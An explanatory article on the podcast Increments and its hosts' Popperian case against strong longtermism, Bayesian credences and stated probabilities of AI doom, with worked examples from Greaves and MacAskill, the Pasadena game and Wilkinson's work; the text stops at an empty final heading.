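# Increments: Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg's podcast and its case against longtermism and AI doom

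## What is Increments, and what philosophy do its hosts start from?

*Increments* is a podcast about philosophy, science and politics by Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, two old friends from Calgary. They released an eight-minute introduction on 19 May 2020, early in the COVID pandemic, and by 3 June 2026 the podcast had reached 104 episodes, roughly one every three weeks. Masrani is a machine learning researcher and Chugg is a statistician. They joke that they argue about everything except machine learning and statistics, but much of the podcast concerns what probability is for and whether anyone can use it to reason about the distant future or the dangers of artificial intelligence.

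Both hosts came to that argument from communities they now criticise. Masrani debated the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Is P Doom Meaningful* (2024), where "P doom" means a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. He recalled taking his doctorate in a lab that built its methods on Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of data. He worked on Bayesian machine learning during the day and read the philosopher of science Karl Popper at night. Masrani estimates that about three quarters of two of Popper's books concern probability and its misuse. Chugg studied mathematics and computer science, tried law school briefly and then began a doctorate in statistics at Carnegie Mellon University. He also came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Masrani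 recommends that newcomers start with the first ten episodes, in which the two friends began arguing about effective altruism. Chugg now says that Popper's account of knowledge makes more sense to him than any other he has met, though he dislikes being labelled a Popperian.

In many episodes of *Increments*, the hosts argue with each other. In others they work slowly through Popper's essay collection *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), out of order. They released their fourth episode on chapter 10 in April 2026. They also interview guests, including the physicist David Deutsch, the political writer Jonathan Rauch and the computer scientist Ben Recht. Their subjects include landfill and recycling, voting systems, free will, Montessori schools and libertarianism, which has four episodes. Masrani explains this range by saying that epistemology, the study of how we know what we know, underlies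 them all.

### Critical rationalism

Popper called his epistemology critical rationalism. On this view, knowledge grows through guessing explanations and eliminating errors by criticism, never through proving or confirming theories. Chugg compares this to how a child learns to ride a bicycle, by trying something, falling off and trying something else.

Popper's favourite scientific example was the eclipse of 1919. Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that starlight passing close to the Sun should bend by about 1.75 seconds of arc, roughly twice the Newtonian figure. Astronomers could check this only when the Moon covered the Sun, so the British astronomer Arthur Eddington organised expeditions to photograph the stars around it during the eclipse. The stars appeared shifted by about the amount Einstein had predicted. Popper, then a teenager in Vienna, was impressed by the risk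 Einstein had taken, since a clear failure to find the shift would have refuted the theory.

Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, using an example that Masrani retells in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour*. One man pushes a child into the water to drown it. Another man dies trying to save the child. An Adlerian can attribute both acts to feelings of inferiority by saying that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. Adler's admirers thought it a strength that the theory could explain such different acts, but Popper thought it a defect because nothing anybody did could count against the theory.

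Eddington's photographs did not prove Einstein right. A universal law covers endlessly many cases and nobody can check them all, while a single genuine counterexample is enough, as a matter of logic, to refute it. Popper's word for a theory that has survived severe tests is "corroborated", and scientists may keep such a theory as the best available until a better one replaces it. He drew the whole process as a chain, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*:

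P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is the initial problem, here the clash between Newton's instantaneous gravity and Einstein's earlier theory of relativity. TT is the tentative theory (general relativity), EE is the attempt at error elimination (the eclipse test), and P₂ is the new problem that results. General relativity's P₂ is still unsolved, since the theory does not account for effects at the subatomic scale.

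Popper accepted that in practice one contrary observation never settles whether a theory is false, because a photograph can be blurred or an instrument badly set. At some point scientists have to agree to accept a report as true. He compared them to a jury, whose verdict a later court can overturn. He also acknowledged that some theories can't be tested but can still be criticized. Critics can ask whether a theory solves the problem it was meant to solve, whether a rival solves it better, and whether the theory has merely moved the problem elsewhere. The hosts discussed this part of Popper's work on *Increments* in December 2023. They need it because no experiment will settle most of their disputes about ethics and the far future.

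### What Deutsch added

Many people now come to Popper through Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, as Masrani did. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch proposes that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that its details cannot be changed without spoiling its account of the facts. He uses the seasons as an example. The Greeks said that winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. A story about another goddess with a different grievance would explain winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for part of the year. Changing the angle of the tilt would give the wrong day lengths, and without any tilt the explanation could not account for Australia having summer in January.

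The test is easy to apply to myths but harder to apply to two serious rival explanations, because Deutsch gives no measure of how hard an explanation is to vary. Bruce Nielson, a frequent guest of the hosts, emphasizes boldness instead. On his own podcast, *The Theory of Anything*, he says that Popper's method differs from everyday reasoning in the choice to make theories bold and risky, and that anyone who forgets this goes back to everyday reasoning but calls it something grander.

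Deutsch also calls people universal explainers, meaning that any person can in principle understand anything that anyone can understand. From this he draws a principle of optimism, which holds that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge and that with the right knowledge people can solve any problem that the laws of physics do not make insoluble. The principle is only about what is possible, so a civilisation could still collapse because nobody solved a soluble problem in time. Masrani goes further than the principle. When Shapira asked him whether humanity's next hundred years felt like a solid bridge or a rickety one, he answered that he was an optimist and did not think it would collapse.

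### Popper's argument against predicting history

The hosts' suspicion of long-range forecasts comes from an argument in the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His targets were the historicists, above all the Marxists, who believed that history follows laws towards a fixed end. In outline:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because to predict tomorrow's discovery in full would be to have made it today.
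3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Even Popper's followers disagree about how much this rules out. Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast on Deutsch's ideas, wrote in 2023 that all predictions involving people are prophecies, meaning they are worthless. Masrani objected that step 3 covers only "the future course of human history" and that people forecast each other's behaviour all the time. For example, he predicts that his landlord will be upset if he stops paying rent. If every such prediction had to be wrong, he could reverse it and be right, so some predictions about people must come true. This logic is sound, but it doesn't show which predictions will come true, and Masrani grants that we find out only by making them and checking.

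Masrani's test case was Javier Milei, the economist whom Argentina had just elected president. Milei had written that if the government lifted its currency controls without a great surge of confidence following, inflation would climb to 150 percent in the better case and about 450 percent in the worse. Masrani accepts this kind of forecast because it specifies a condition and a result that anyone can later check. But Milei had also predicted an economic "singularity", an age of radical abundance, at no particular date, which Masrani considers prophecy.

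Step 2 holds for the content of a discovery, but not obviously for the fact that a discovery will come or for its rough effects. An engineer can expect next year's batteries to store more energy without knowing the chemistry involved. The argument is therefore strongest against detailed accounts of a future that depends on ideas nobody has had yet, and weak against forecasts in which new ideas matter little or only their general direction matters. A forecaster who says "perhaps one chance in five" also hasn't claimed to know the course of history, so the hosts need further arguments, which they offer, to show that such a number is meaningless.

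### Credences and expected values

Those arguments are against Bayesian epistemology, the view that rational beliefs come in degrees that obey the rules of probability, and that a reasoner should update these degrees by Bayes' theorem. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.3 would think 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains.

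Bayes' theorem gives the new credence in a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Say a shopper has a credence of 0.2 that a shop is closed today. The lights will be off with probability 0.9 if it is closed and 0.1 if it is open. She arrives and the lights are off. The probability that the shop is closed with its lights off was 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that it is open with its lights off was 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so her credence that it is closed should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

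People can use their credences, or degrees of belief, to choose between actions by comparing expected values. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can fund a clinic that will certainly save 10 lives, or research with a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving none. The expected values are 10 lives and 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 lives, so a donor who goes by expected value funds the research, even though it will probably save nobody. Effective altruists compare causes this way. Some of them count everyone who might ever live, and conclude that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most when we choose what to do now, a claim called strong longtermism.

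The movement overlaps with the rationalists, the community around the website LessWrong and writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, most of whom favour Bayesian epistemology. Shapira, who has worried about AI since reading Yudkowsky in 2007, favours it too. He told the hosts that he does not really change his mind. He holds many hypotheses at once, each with a weight, and combines them to make predictions. Chugg objected that nobody designs a satellite this way. Engineers use general relativity, a theory known to be false in some respects, and do not average it with its rivals. Shapira replied that he gave more than 99 percent of the weight to his leading hypothesis about how the physics would behave. The two were discussing different claims, because a Bayesian can be nearly certain that relativity is accurate enough for satellites while thinking it very unlikely to be exactly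 true.

Neither host objects to Bayesian statistics, which uses Bayes' theorem to analyse data, and Masrani calls it amazing. But he refuses on principle to put numbers on his beliefs.

### Two challenges to the starting point

Much of the podcast's case depends on Popper's theory of knowledge, and the hosts have invited people on to argue that he was wrong. Tamler Sommers, a philosopher at the University of Houston, came on in October 2024 for the episode *The Problem of Induction, Relitigated*. The problem comes from David Hume. We expect the future to resemble the past, but we cannot prove by logic alone that it will, since the Sun could fail to rise without contradiction. Nor can we appeal to the past success of such expectations, because that assumes the future will resemble the past.

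Sommers and his co-host, the psychologist David Pizarro, had discussed Popper's answer two weeks earlier on their podcast, in Very Bad Wizards' *The Scandal of Philosophy* (2024). Popper claimed that science works without induction, by proposing theories and deducing consequences that might refute them. They objected that this shows only which theories have survived so far, that it gives no reason to rely on those theories tomorrow, and that countless silly theories have survived too. The reply that some theories are better corroborated than others looked to them like induction by another name. They also insisted that nobody was asking for certainty, only for a reason to think one prediction more sensible than another.

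The hosts begin their answer by denying that induction happens at all. In their December 2023 episode, they argued that Newton could not have derived his laws from the data, despite saying he had, because any finite set of observations fits infinitely many theories. Chugg adds that giving up on certainty does not mean giving up on truth. With Sommers, they also discussed why Popper put explanation ahead of prediction, and whether whiskey might taste like orange juice next week. Deutsch's test helps somewhat with the whiskey question, because the theory that the taste will change is the ordinary theory plus an unexplained exception, which could as easily have specified milk instead of orange juice, or next month instead of next week.

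These replies explain well where theories come from, but they do less to answer Sommers's question, since someone can still ask why nature should favour explanations without arbitrary exceptions. Philosophers disagree about how much Popper achieved. Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, credits him with solving the problem of induction itself but not the practical problem of what to rely on when we act. Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, thinks the project was bound to fail because science needs inductive inference. The gap matters for Masrani in particular because, although he is surely right about his landlord, Sommers is asking for his reason to prefer that prediction to its opposite.

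Kasra, who writes the blog Bits of Wonder, made a broader complaint in February 2025. In his essay "The Deutschian Deadend" he claims that Popper and Deutsch are wrong in some fundamental ways and that many of their ideas will stay in the footnotes of the history of philosophy. On *Increments* he and the hosts discussed whether observation always depends on theory, as Popper held, and whether some disciplines are more reliable than others and need different methods of criticism. They also distinguished Popper from Deutsch, and both from "Deutsch's bulldogs", his more combative followers. Masrani had already told Shapira that for about five years he thought he had understood Popper from Deutsch's books, but found when he read *Conjectures and Refutations* that he had not. Separating Popper from Deutsch is a fair defence against complaints about Deutsch's circle, but not against complaints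 about Popper himself.

The hosts have since partly conceded one of those. Popper wanted to say that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, as Einstein's may be closer than Newton's. He defined the closer theory, roughly, as the one with more true consequences and no more false ones, or fewer false ones and no fewer true. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another under this definition, because any gain in true consequences brings new false ones. In their April 2026 episode, Chugg and Masrani went through why the formal definition fails. Popper fell back on using the idea as an informal guide. That leaves his followers without an agreed way to say how much more trustworthy one flawed theory is than another, which is what Kasra's question about reliability was asking.

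## Why do the hosts reject strong longtermism, and how did effective altruists reply?

In December 2020 Masrani and Chugg released episode 17, "Against Longtermism", and each wrote an accompanying essay. They were responding to *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), a working paper by two Oxford philosophers, Hilary Greaves and effective altruism co-founder William MacAskill. The paper argues that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is one of the few with the best effects on the very long run, meaning everything after the next 100 or even 1,000 years. It adds that a first assessment of an action can often "simply ignore" its earlier effects, except to break ties. Both hosts quote that sentence as the central claim they oppose.

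### The Shivani example

Greaves and MacAskill start from two assumptions. One is that the future is vast in expectation. If civilisation has a 1 percent chance of surviving for the billion years that the Earth stays habitable, with 10 billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is

0.01 × 10,000,000 centuries × 10 billion people = 10¹⁵

or one quadrillion. They consider this conservative because it leaves out the settlement of space. The other assumption is that a benefit does not count for less merely because it comes later. Without it the argument fails: at a discount of 1 percent a year, everything after the first century carries only about 37 percent of the total weight, however long the future lasts.

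A vast future matters to a donor only if she can affect it, and the effects of most actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for conditions that tend to persist once the world enters them. Extinction is the obvious example. They also suggest a world government with no rivals to overthrow it, and an AI whose goals could be copied indefinitely.

Their example is Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 who wants to do as much good as she can. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, saves a life for about every $3,500, so her gift would save about 3 lives. Alternatively, she could try to improve a future world government. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that such a government has a 1 percent chance of arising within a century. A billion dollars of good grants would raise the well-being of the average life under it by 0.1 percent, with a 0.1 percent chance that the improvement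 lasts until civilisation ends. Shivani's gift is one hundred-thousandth of a billion dollars, and they credit her with that share of the effect:

0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.00001 = 10⁻¹³

This is 1 in 10 trillion. Multiplying it by a quadrillion lives gives 100 lives, compared with 3 from the bed nets. One of the four factors is a gain in well-being, not a probability, so the 100 lives are the sum of slight improvements to a great many lives. In a second example, a billion dollars lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) by 0.001 percent. Shivani's share is then a reduction of 1 in 10 billion, worth 100,000 lives.

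Greaves and MacAskill agree that people could debate these numbers. They think they need only one action with a non-negligible chance of a lasting effect. If the evidence for every candidate is too weak, they say, Shivani could fund research into which would work.

### Measured and invented numbers

In *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, Masrani (2020) objects that Shivani is comparing two different kinds of number. The malaria figure comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works from field data others can check, but nobody measured the 1 percent, the 0.1 percent or the 0.001 percent. Masrani also argues that Shivani would have no reason to move her money if Greaves and MacAskill had assumed ten trillion future people. That is true of the world-government grant, which would then save one life, but the AI grant would still save 1,000. Finally, he imagines someone inventing "super x-risks"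 with even larger stakes and using the same reasoning to take money from ordinary existential risks.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had moved from pure mathematics into effective altruism, defended longtermism in the comments under Masrani's forum post. He pointed out that GiveWell's estimates also contain subjective judgements, though he agreed that anyone who used the Shivani reasoning in earnest would rightly get a lot of criticism. Chugg accepts that GiveWell's estimates and longtermist ones differ in degree, but he thinks we should be more sceptical the more subjective an estimate is.

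The sign of these numbers is at least as doubtful as their size. Michael St Jules, another commenter, observed that any intervention can backfire, for instance by speeding up AI more than it helps to make AI safe. For the AI example to work, spending a billion dollars must be 0.001 percentage points more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, and nobody knows how to measure a difference that small. One of the two organisations that Greaves and MacAskill suggest Shivani might fund for AI safety is OpenAI, which has since become a leader in the race to build more powerful AI. People who worry about AI still disagree about whether such a donation would have lowered the risk or raised it.

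In a later version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill address this worry, which they call cluelessness. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, they distinguish five forms of it and conclude that none undermines their argument. They treat fanaticism, the pursuit of tiny probabilities of enormous value, as one of the most pressing objections, and reply in part that refusing to pursue them also has implausible consequences. For example, a woman might swap a certain benefit for a 99.9 percent chance of one a thousand times larger, then keep swapping on the same terms. After tens of thousands of swaps, she would have a tiny chance of an immense benefit. To avoid this, she must at some point refuse a vastly larger prize because of a trivial loss of probability. The dilemma is real, but it assumes she knows the probabilities, and Masrani denies that Shivani does.

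### Is longtermism irrefutable, and does it hinder progress?

In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Chugg (2020) argues that a longtermist can answer any doubt about the probabilities by raising the number of future people. If Shivani thinks the AI grant is a hundred times less effective, it still saves more lives than bed nets. (Chugg says more than twice as many, but on the paper's arithmetic it is 1,000 lives to 3.) If she thinks it is trillions of times less effective, a longtermist can bring in a figure of 10⁶⁴ future beings, which Chugg attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the grant again looks better than bed nets. Chugg compares this to an astrologer's promise that there is struggle in our future.

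This complaint is fair when applied to the calculation, since estimates of future population differ by dozens of orders of magnitude and no one alive will see them tested. But strong longtermism can still be criticised. Popper allowed that people can criticise theories they cannot test, and the hosts do so in their own essays. Greaves and MacAskill also say that a small chance of a huge payoff is not always the best option, and that the answer depends on the numbers.

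Chugg also argues that longtermism would stop moral progress, because progress depends on correcting mistakes and we can't get feedback from the far future. Nobody before the industrial revolution could have foreseen the need for an eight-hour working day. If people had adopted longtermism a century ago, he says, they would have ignored factory farming, HIV/AIDS and measles. Here he differs from Masrani, who argued that we should be biased towards the present because tomorrow may never come. That is a reason to discount uncertain benefits, which Greaves and MacAskill already do, but not to value a benefit less just because it comes later. Chugg agrees with Greaves and MacAskill that time is morally irrelevant, but argues that it matters for solving problems.

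Greaves and MacAskill had partly anticipated the historical example. They say in a footnote that strong longtermism is less likely to hold for a philanthropist of 100 or 1,000 years ago, because the technologies that might make a world government permanent are recent. Cotton-Barratt added that he did not think anyone should ignore the next century. He thought its effects matter mostly as means to later ones, and he expected longtermist advice to end up close to the old duty of leaving the world a little better for one's descendants. Masrani said he hoped so, but he thought Greaves and MacAskill had written something else.

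Chugg answered that attention is limited. He thinks the label adds nothing if longtermists work only on present problems, and that if they don't, they erode progress to the extent that they neglect real problems. The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than the language of the essays suggests. Chugg would keep funding work against pandemics and nuclear war because those threaten people already alive, but he left AI off that list.

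### Is the expected value of the future undefined?

Most of the forum argument concerned a mathematical claim. Masrani held that the set of possible futures is infinite, because to any list of futures we can add one in which someone shouts "1", another in which someone shouts "2", and so on. He then used an example from Deutsch, an endless row of alternating black and white balls. Half of the balls seem to be black, but because there are infinitely many of each colour, we can rearrange them to put two black ones after every white one, and then two thirds seem to be black. Masrani concluded that if the black balls represent futures in which humanity dies out, neither the probability of extinction nor the expected size of the future has any meaning.

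Having infinitely many outcomes is not enough to cause this trouble. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives n dollars if that takes n tosses. The number of tosses has no upper limit, so there are infinitely many possible payments. The probability of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, and the expected payment is

1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2

The terms add up to 2 in any order. Max Daniel made the general point on the forum that the balls show only that we cannot assign probabilities to an infinite set by counting, and that there are many other ways to assign them. The shouted numbers don't affect the expected population either, since a future in which someone shouts "7" need not contain more people than one in which she shouts "8". Masrani clarified that he meant only that nobody can say which probabilities for an infinite set are right without data, not that none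 exist.

Some expectations really are undefined, though, and Masrani found a better example after the debate. In the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published in 2004, someone again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, she wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is even. Multiplying each payment by its probability, 1/2ⁿ, gives

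1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

Added in this order, the terms have a sum that approaches 0.69. If we alternate one gain with two losses (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …), the sum of the same terms approaches 0.35. The gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses, so we can reach any total by choosing the order. The game doesn't specify a correct order, so it has no expected value.

The problem also spreads to everyday choices. In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* (2021), Masrani borrows an example from the philosophical literature in which someone is choosing between pizza and Chinese food. If she gives any nonzero probability to playing the Pasadena game after the pizza, the expected value of ordering pizza contains an undefined term and is itself undefined. The same goes for the Chinese food, so she can't use expected value to choose between them.

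### Does the argument prove too much?

Effective altruists objected that Masrani's reasoning would rule out sensible probabilities. Daniel said it would stop him from estimating how many guests would come to his Christmas party. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that infinitely many things can happen while a die is in the air, since someone could shout any number, yet anyone betting on a 1 should still prefer a six-sided die to a twenty-sided one. Chugg replied that with a die we care only about the six results. Thornley answered that longtermists can likewise sort all futures into two outcomes, humanity going extinct before 2100 or not, and use these to set a minimum on the value of reducing the risk of extinction.

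This defends the probability of extinction, which is only half of the calculation. A longtermist also needs a value for the outcome in which humanity survives, and that means averaging over everything that might happen after 2100. It is easy to find a minimum for that average if the future is sure to be good on balance, but there may be none if the future could also be bad without limit.

Cotton-Barratt had two objections to the argument. First, if we were certain that the universe was finite and would end by some date, every expected value would be defined again, and he doubted that Masrani would then drop his complaints. Second, the argument would forbid expected values even in practical decisions where they have a good record. Masrani answered the first objection by saying that physics comes in later, when we assign probability zero to impossible futures. But if physics leaves only finitely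 many futures with a positive probability, expected values would be defined, which was Cotton-Barratt's point. Masrani's better reply was that nobody can be certain how large the universe is or how long it will last.

In 2021, Masrani answered the charge that his argument proves too much by saying that probability is a tool. We give each face of a die a probability of 1/6 because that is useful, and we may choose other numbers if the die lands in sand. Likewise, someone planning a party can estimate how many guests will come, and a statistician can assume that no one will ever face a Pasadena game. On his view, only someone who believes that rationality requires a credence for every possibility has to include the game. Masrani recognized that a longtermist could also call her assumptions useful, but he replied that she must then defend them with data or a physical theory, and that she has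 neither.

This answers the dice and party-guest examples, but it also weakens Masrani's mathematical objection. If people may assume infinities away whenever that is useful, infinity is no longer a problem for longtermists in particular, which leaves Masrani with his earlier complaint about numbers without data. That complaint applies to some longtermist numbers more than others. The record of past impacts supports an estimate of the chance that a large asteroid will strike this century, but not of how many people would have lived without the strike. The complaint also doesn't depend on rejecting credences. A later forum essay, also titled *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, names Chugg and Masrani among its influences and argues against strong longtermism while accepting Bayesian epistemology.

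### Wilkinson's repair

Professional philosophers have since taken undefined expectations more seriously than most of the forum did. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) considers people who believe that a life counts equally whenever it is lived, that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in all its lives, and that we should rank actions by expected value. He argues that for them the expected value of every available action may be undefined, so that no action is better than any other.

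His main argument for this is a model of the distant future. He doesn't rely on the possibility that somebody will one day play the Pasadena game, because we might reasonably give that a probability of zero. In the model, life spreads to many settlements, and the expansion of the universe carries them so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. Each settlement may found others or die out, and nobody knows whether the average life in them will be good or bad. Enormous totals of good or bad are unlikely, but as the totals grow, their probability shrinks too slowly to offset their size. Weighted by probability, the good outcomes therefore add up to infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity. As with the pizza, anyone who gives the model any probability above zero faces the problem.

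One solution is to count extreme gains and losses for less than their full size. Wilkinson shows that people who don't want to do this can extend expected value theory. They rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, cut off an equal sliver of probability at each end, and calculate the expected value of the rest. Then they shrink the slivers towards zero and take the value that the result approaches. This method gives the ordinary expected value when one exists, and zero when good and bad are perfectly balanced, as in the simplest version of his model. If the values of two actions don't converge separately, they can compare the actions by applying the same method to the difference between them.

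The repair violates a standard principle called Independence, which holds that if one option is better than another, it stays better when we mix each of them with the same third option. Wilkinson argues that the slivers must be equal because only equal slivers give a balanced prospect its midpoint.

Under Wilkinson's repair, if the distant future is even slightly more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the probability that humanity reaches it, however small, outweighs any finite benefit to people alive today. Shivani would no longer need a quadrillion future lives to justify moving her money. This should trouble the hosts more than the original problem troubled longtermists. Wilkinson calls the result only suggestive, because his method might also fail on a more realistic model. Masrani and Chugg would reject the argument at an earlier step, by declining to assign the model a probability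 at all.

### *What We Owe the Future* and the question of motives

The hosts returned to the subject in October 2022, after MacAskill had published *What We Owe the Future*, a book on longtermism for general readers. In episode 44 of Increments, *Longtermism Revisited* (2022), they asked whether longtermism gives practical guidance and whether a society could really lock in its values for good. They liked some of the book, including its career advice. Chugg also wrote a companion essay, *What we don't owe the future*. In a passage reprinted in Ball's *More Against Longtermism* (2022), he imagines someone in the year 1000 trying to influence our time, who would not recognise our problems. Even someone in 1900 knew nothing of the internet or the atomic bomb. This is a good argument against detailed plans for distant generations. It works less well against preventing extinction, because a person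 in 1900 did not need to foresee the internet to know that human extinction would rule out future inventions.

In episode 44, the hosts also asked whether the book described longtermism as its followers practised it. They cited a longtermist blogger who feared that readers would feel tricked when they joined effective altruism and found that most people there considered AI the top longtermist priority. In January 2026 they devoted episode 97 to the stronger suspicion that effective altruism had been a front for AI safety from the beginning.

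Much of the hosts' evidence came from *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023) by Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. She spent four years reading the movement's online discussions and drew on 4,836 texts. She argues that effective altruists talked to the public and new recruits about global poverty, while the core of the movement cared about AI and other existential risks. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often convinced later by the arguments for reducing existential risk. The hosts added a comment from Felicifia, a defunct utilitarian forum, by a self-described leader of the poverty charity Giving What We Can. The commenter advised a sister organisation to talk publicly about lives saved, let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk, and direct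 resources to it if a good opportunity arose.

Most of this also fits a more innocent account. MacAskill was describing people who heard an argument and changed their minds, and he published the remark. Gleiberman herself says the agenda was "hidden in plain sight", and she quotes several of the movement's leaders complaining that the public wrongly took effective altruism to be only about poverty. People running a front would have little reason to correct that mistake, or to send many millions of dollars to GiveWell's charities, as effective altruists were still doing when Chugg wrote his essay in 2020. The Felicifia comment is harder to explain innocently, because its writer recommends one message for the public and another for insiders. It is good evidence that at least one organiser managed the movement's image this way, but not that the founders were indifferent to the poor.

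## Can beliefs about the future be given probabilities?

Masrani objected that nobody had measured the numbers behind Shivani's donation, and the same objection applies equally to a stated chance that AI will destroy humanity. In November 2024 Chugg and Masrani released episode 76, the first of two debates with Liron Shapira, who began by asking each of them for his P(doom). Chugg said that any number he gave would be a gut hunch that varied wildly from day to day, and that he could not defend or bet on it. Masrani cited his principle against putting numbers on beliefs, but said he believed AI doom belongs with the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. When Shapira asked whether human extinction from any cause within a century was at least more likely than one in a million, Masrani replied that numbers were meaningless.

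### Asteroids and nuclear wars

Shapira suggested comparing extinction with a large asteroid strike. Chugg answered that these are different kinds of event. Astronomers have counted asteroids and can explain their orbits, which gives statisticians data to use. Nobody has a comparable model of geopolitics, so Chugg worries about nuclear war without giving it a probability. He and Masrani say the same of AI.

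Their main target was the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) puts the risk of existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6. He gives 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet. Masrani thinks the AI and asteroid estimates need different names, because the asteroid estimate comes from counting, while the AI estimate comes from a hunch and gains unearned authority from sharing the name. He doesn't mind people grading the strength of their beliefs from 1 to 10, as patients do for their doctors, but he objects to calling the grade a probability.

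The distinction is real, but Masrani didn't keep to it in his own answer. When he compared AI doom to the Rapture, another event for which nobody has data, he told listeners roughly how much to worry, in a form that is harder to challenge than a number.

Shapira said he felt confident that nuclear war was more than ten times as likely as an asteroid strike. Chugg asked what would make such an estimate right, since all three men took the world to be deterministic and so had no real chance "out there" to measure. Shapira's standard was Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts from the weighted mixture. Shapira regards his own guesses as approximations to this procedure, but no computer can carry it out in full, so nobody can check how close his 50% estimate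 that the world will end within about 20 years comes to its result. The only good reason to trust such guesses would be that similar guesses have been accurate before.

### Popper's theory of content

The hosts also have an argument that doesn't depend on missing data. Popper defined the content of a statement as everything that follows from it logically. In *Conjectures and Refutations* he takes the forecasts "it will rain on Friday" (a) and "it will be fine on Saturday" (b), and joins them into a third, ab. The joint forecast says at least as much as either half, and is at most as probable:

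Ct(a) ≤ Ct(ab) ≥ Ct(b)

P(a) ≥ P(ab) ≤ P(b)

If rain on Friday has a probability of 0.4, fine weather on Saturday has a probability of 0.5, and the two are independent, the probability of both is only 0.2. The forecast "it will rain on Friday or it won't" is certain but useless. Masrani concludes that scientists, who want bold theories such as Newton's and Einstein's, must want improbable ones. He told Shapira that anyone who wanted high probability could fill the textbooks with tautologies.

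Bayesians can accept both inequalities, since the second is a rule of probability. They can also want accurate credences without wanting high ones. A farmer deciding whether to cut hay on Friday prefers a forecast that covers both days, but she still needs to know how far to trust it. Popper has a good argument against ranking theories by probability alone, but it doesn't settle how far the farmer should trust the forecast.

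Shapira tested the theory of content with an example. A drunk friend flips an ordinary-looking quarter ten times, gets HHHTHTHHHT, and announces that the coin always lands in that order. His hypothesis has far more content than "the coin is fair", because it predicts every result. Both hosts wanted to flip the coin again, which would probably settle it in seconds. When pressed to guess first, they rejected the friend's claim because they couldn't think of a plausible mechanism. Masrani added that the possible explanations (a magic thumb, telekinesis, a simulation) were easy to vary.

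Shapira called this background knowledge his prior, and gave a trick coin 3 percent. The arithmetic supports him. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible orders, so if the 3 percent is spread evenly across them, a coin rigged for this particular order starts at 0.03/1,024 and was certain to produce these flips. The fair coin starts at 0.97 and had a 1/1,024 chance of producing them. The odds therefore stay at 3 to 97, and the perfect fit is no evidence of a trick coin, because the friend chose his hypothesis afterwards. The hosts reached the same verdict without numbers, though content alone would have favoured the drunk friend's hypothesis. Chugg pointed out that Shapira had simply given reasons and then added a number.

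In 1983 Popper and David Miller published what they took to be a proof that probability can't support induction. They split a hypothesis h into "h or e", which follows from the evidence e, and "h or not-e", which they took to be the part of h that goes beyond e. When e comes in, the probability of that second part changes by

P(h or not-e | e) − P(h or not-e) = −(1 − P(h | e)) × (1 − P(e))

which is never positive, so evidence never supports the part that goes beyond it. The algebra is correct, and the main objection is to the split. If e is "it rained today" and h is "it rained today and will rain tomorrow", the part that goes beyond e is naturally "it will rain tomorrow", and today's rain can make that more probable.

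Deutsch has also worked on this theorem, and discussed it in Mindscape's *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*. The theorem came up again when he joined the hosts in October 2024 for *Disagreeing about Belief, Probability, and Truth*. Deutsch and the hosts are allies, but he doubted that belief is a useful way to think about people's ideas at all, while they wanted to keep a version of it without numbers. They also argued about where statistics is useful and whether Deutsch had departed from Popper on abstractions and truth. The dispute over belief matters for Masrani's ten-point scale, which makes sense only if people have beliefs and hold some more strongly than others.

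### Is anyone obliged to have credences?

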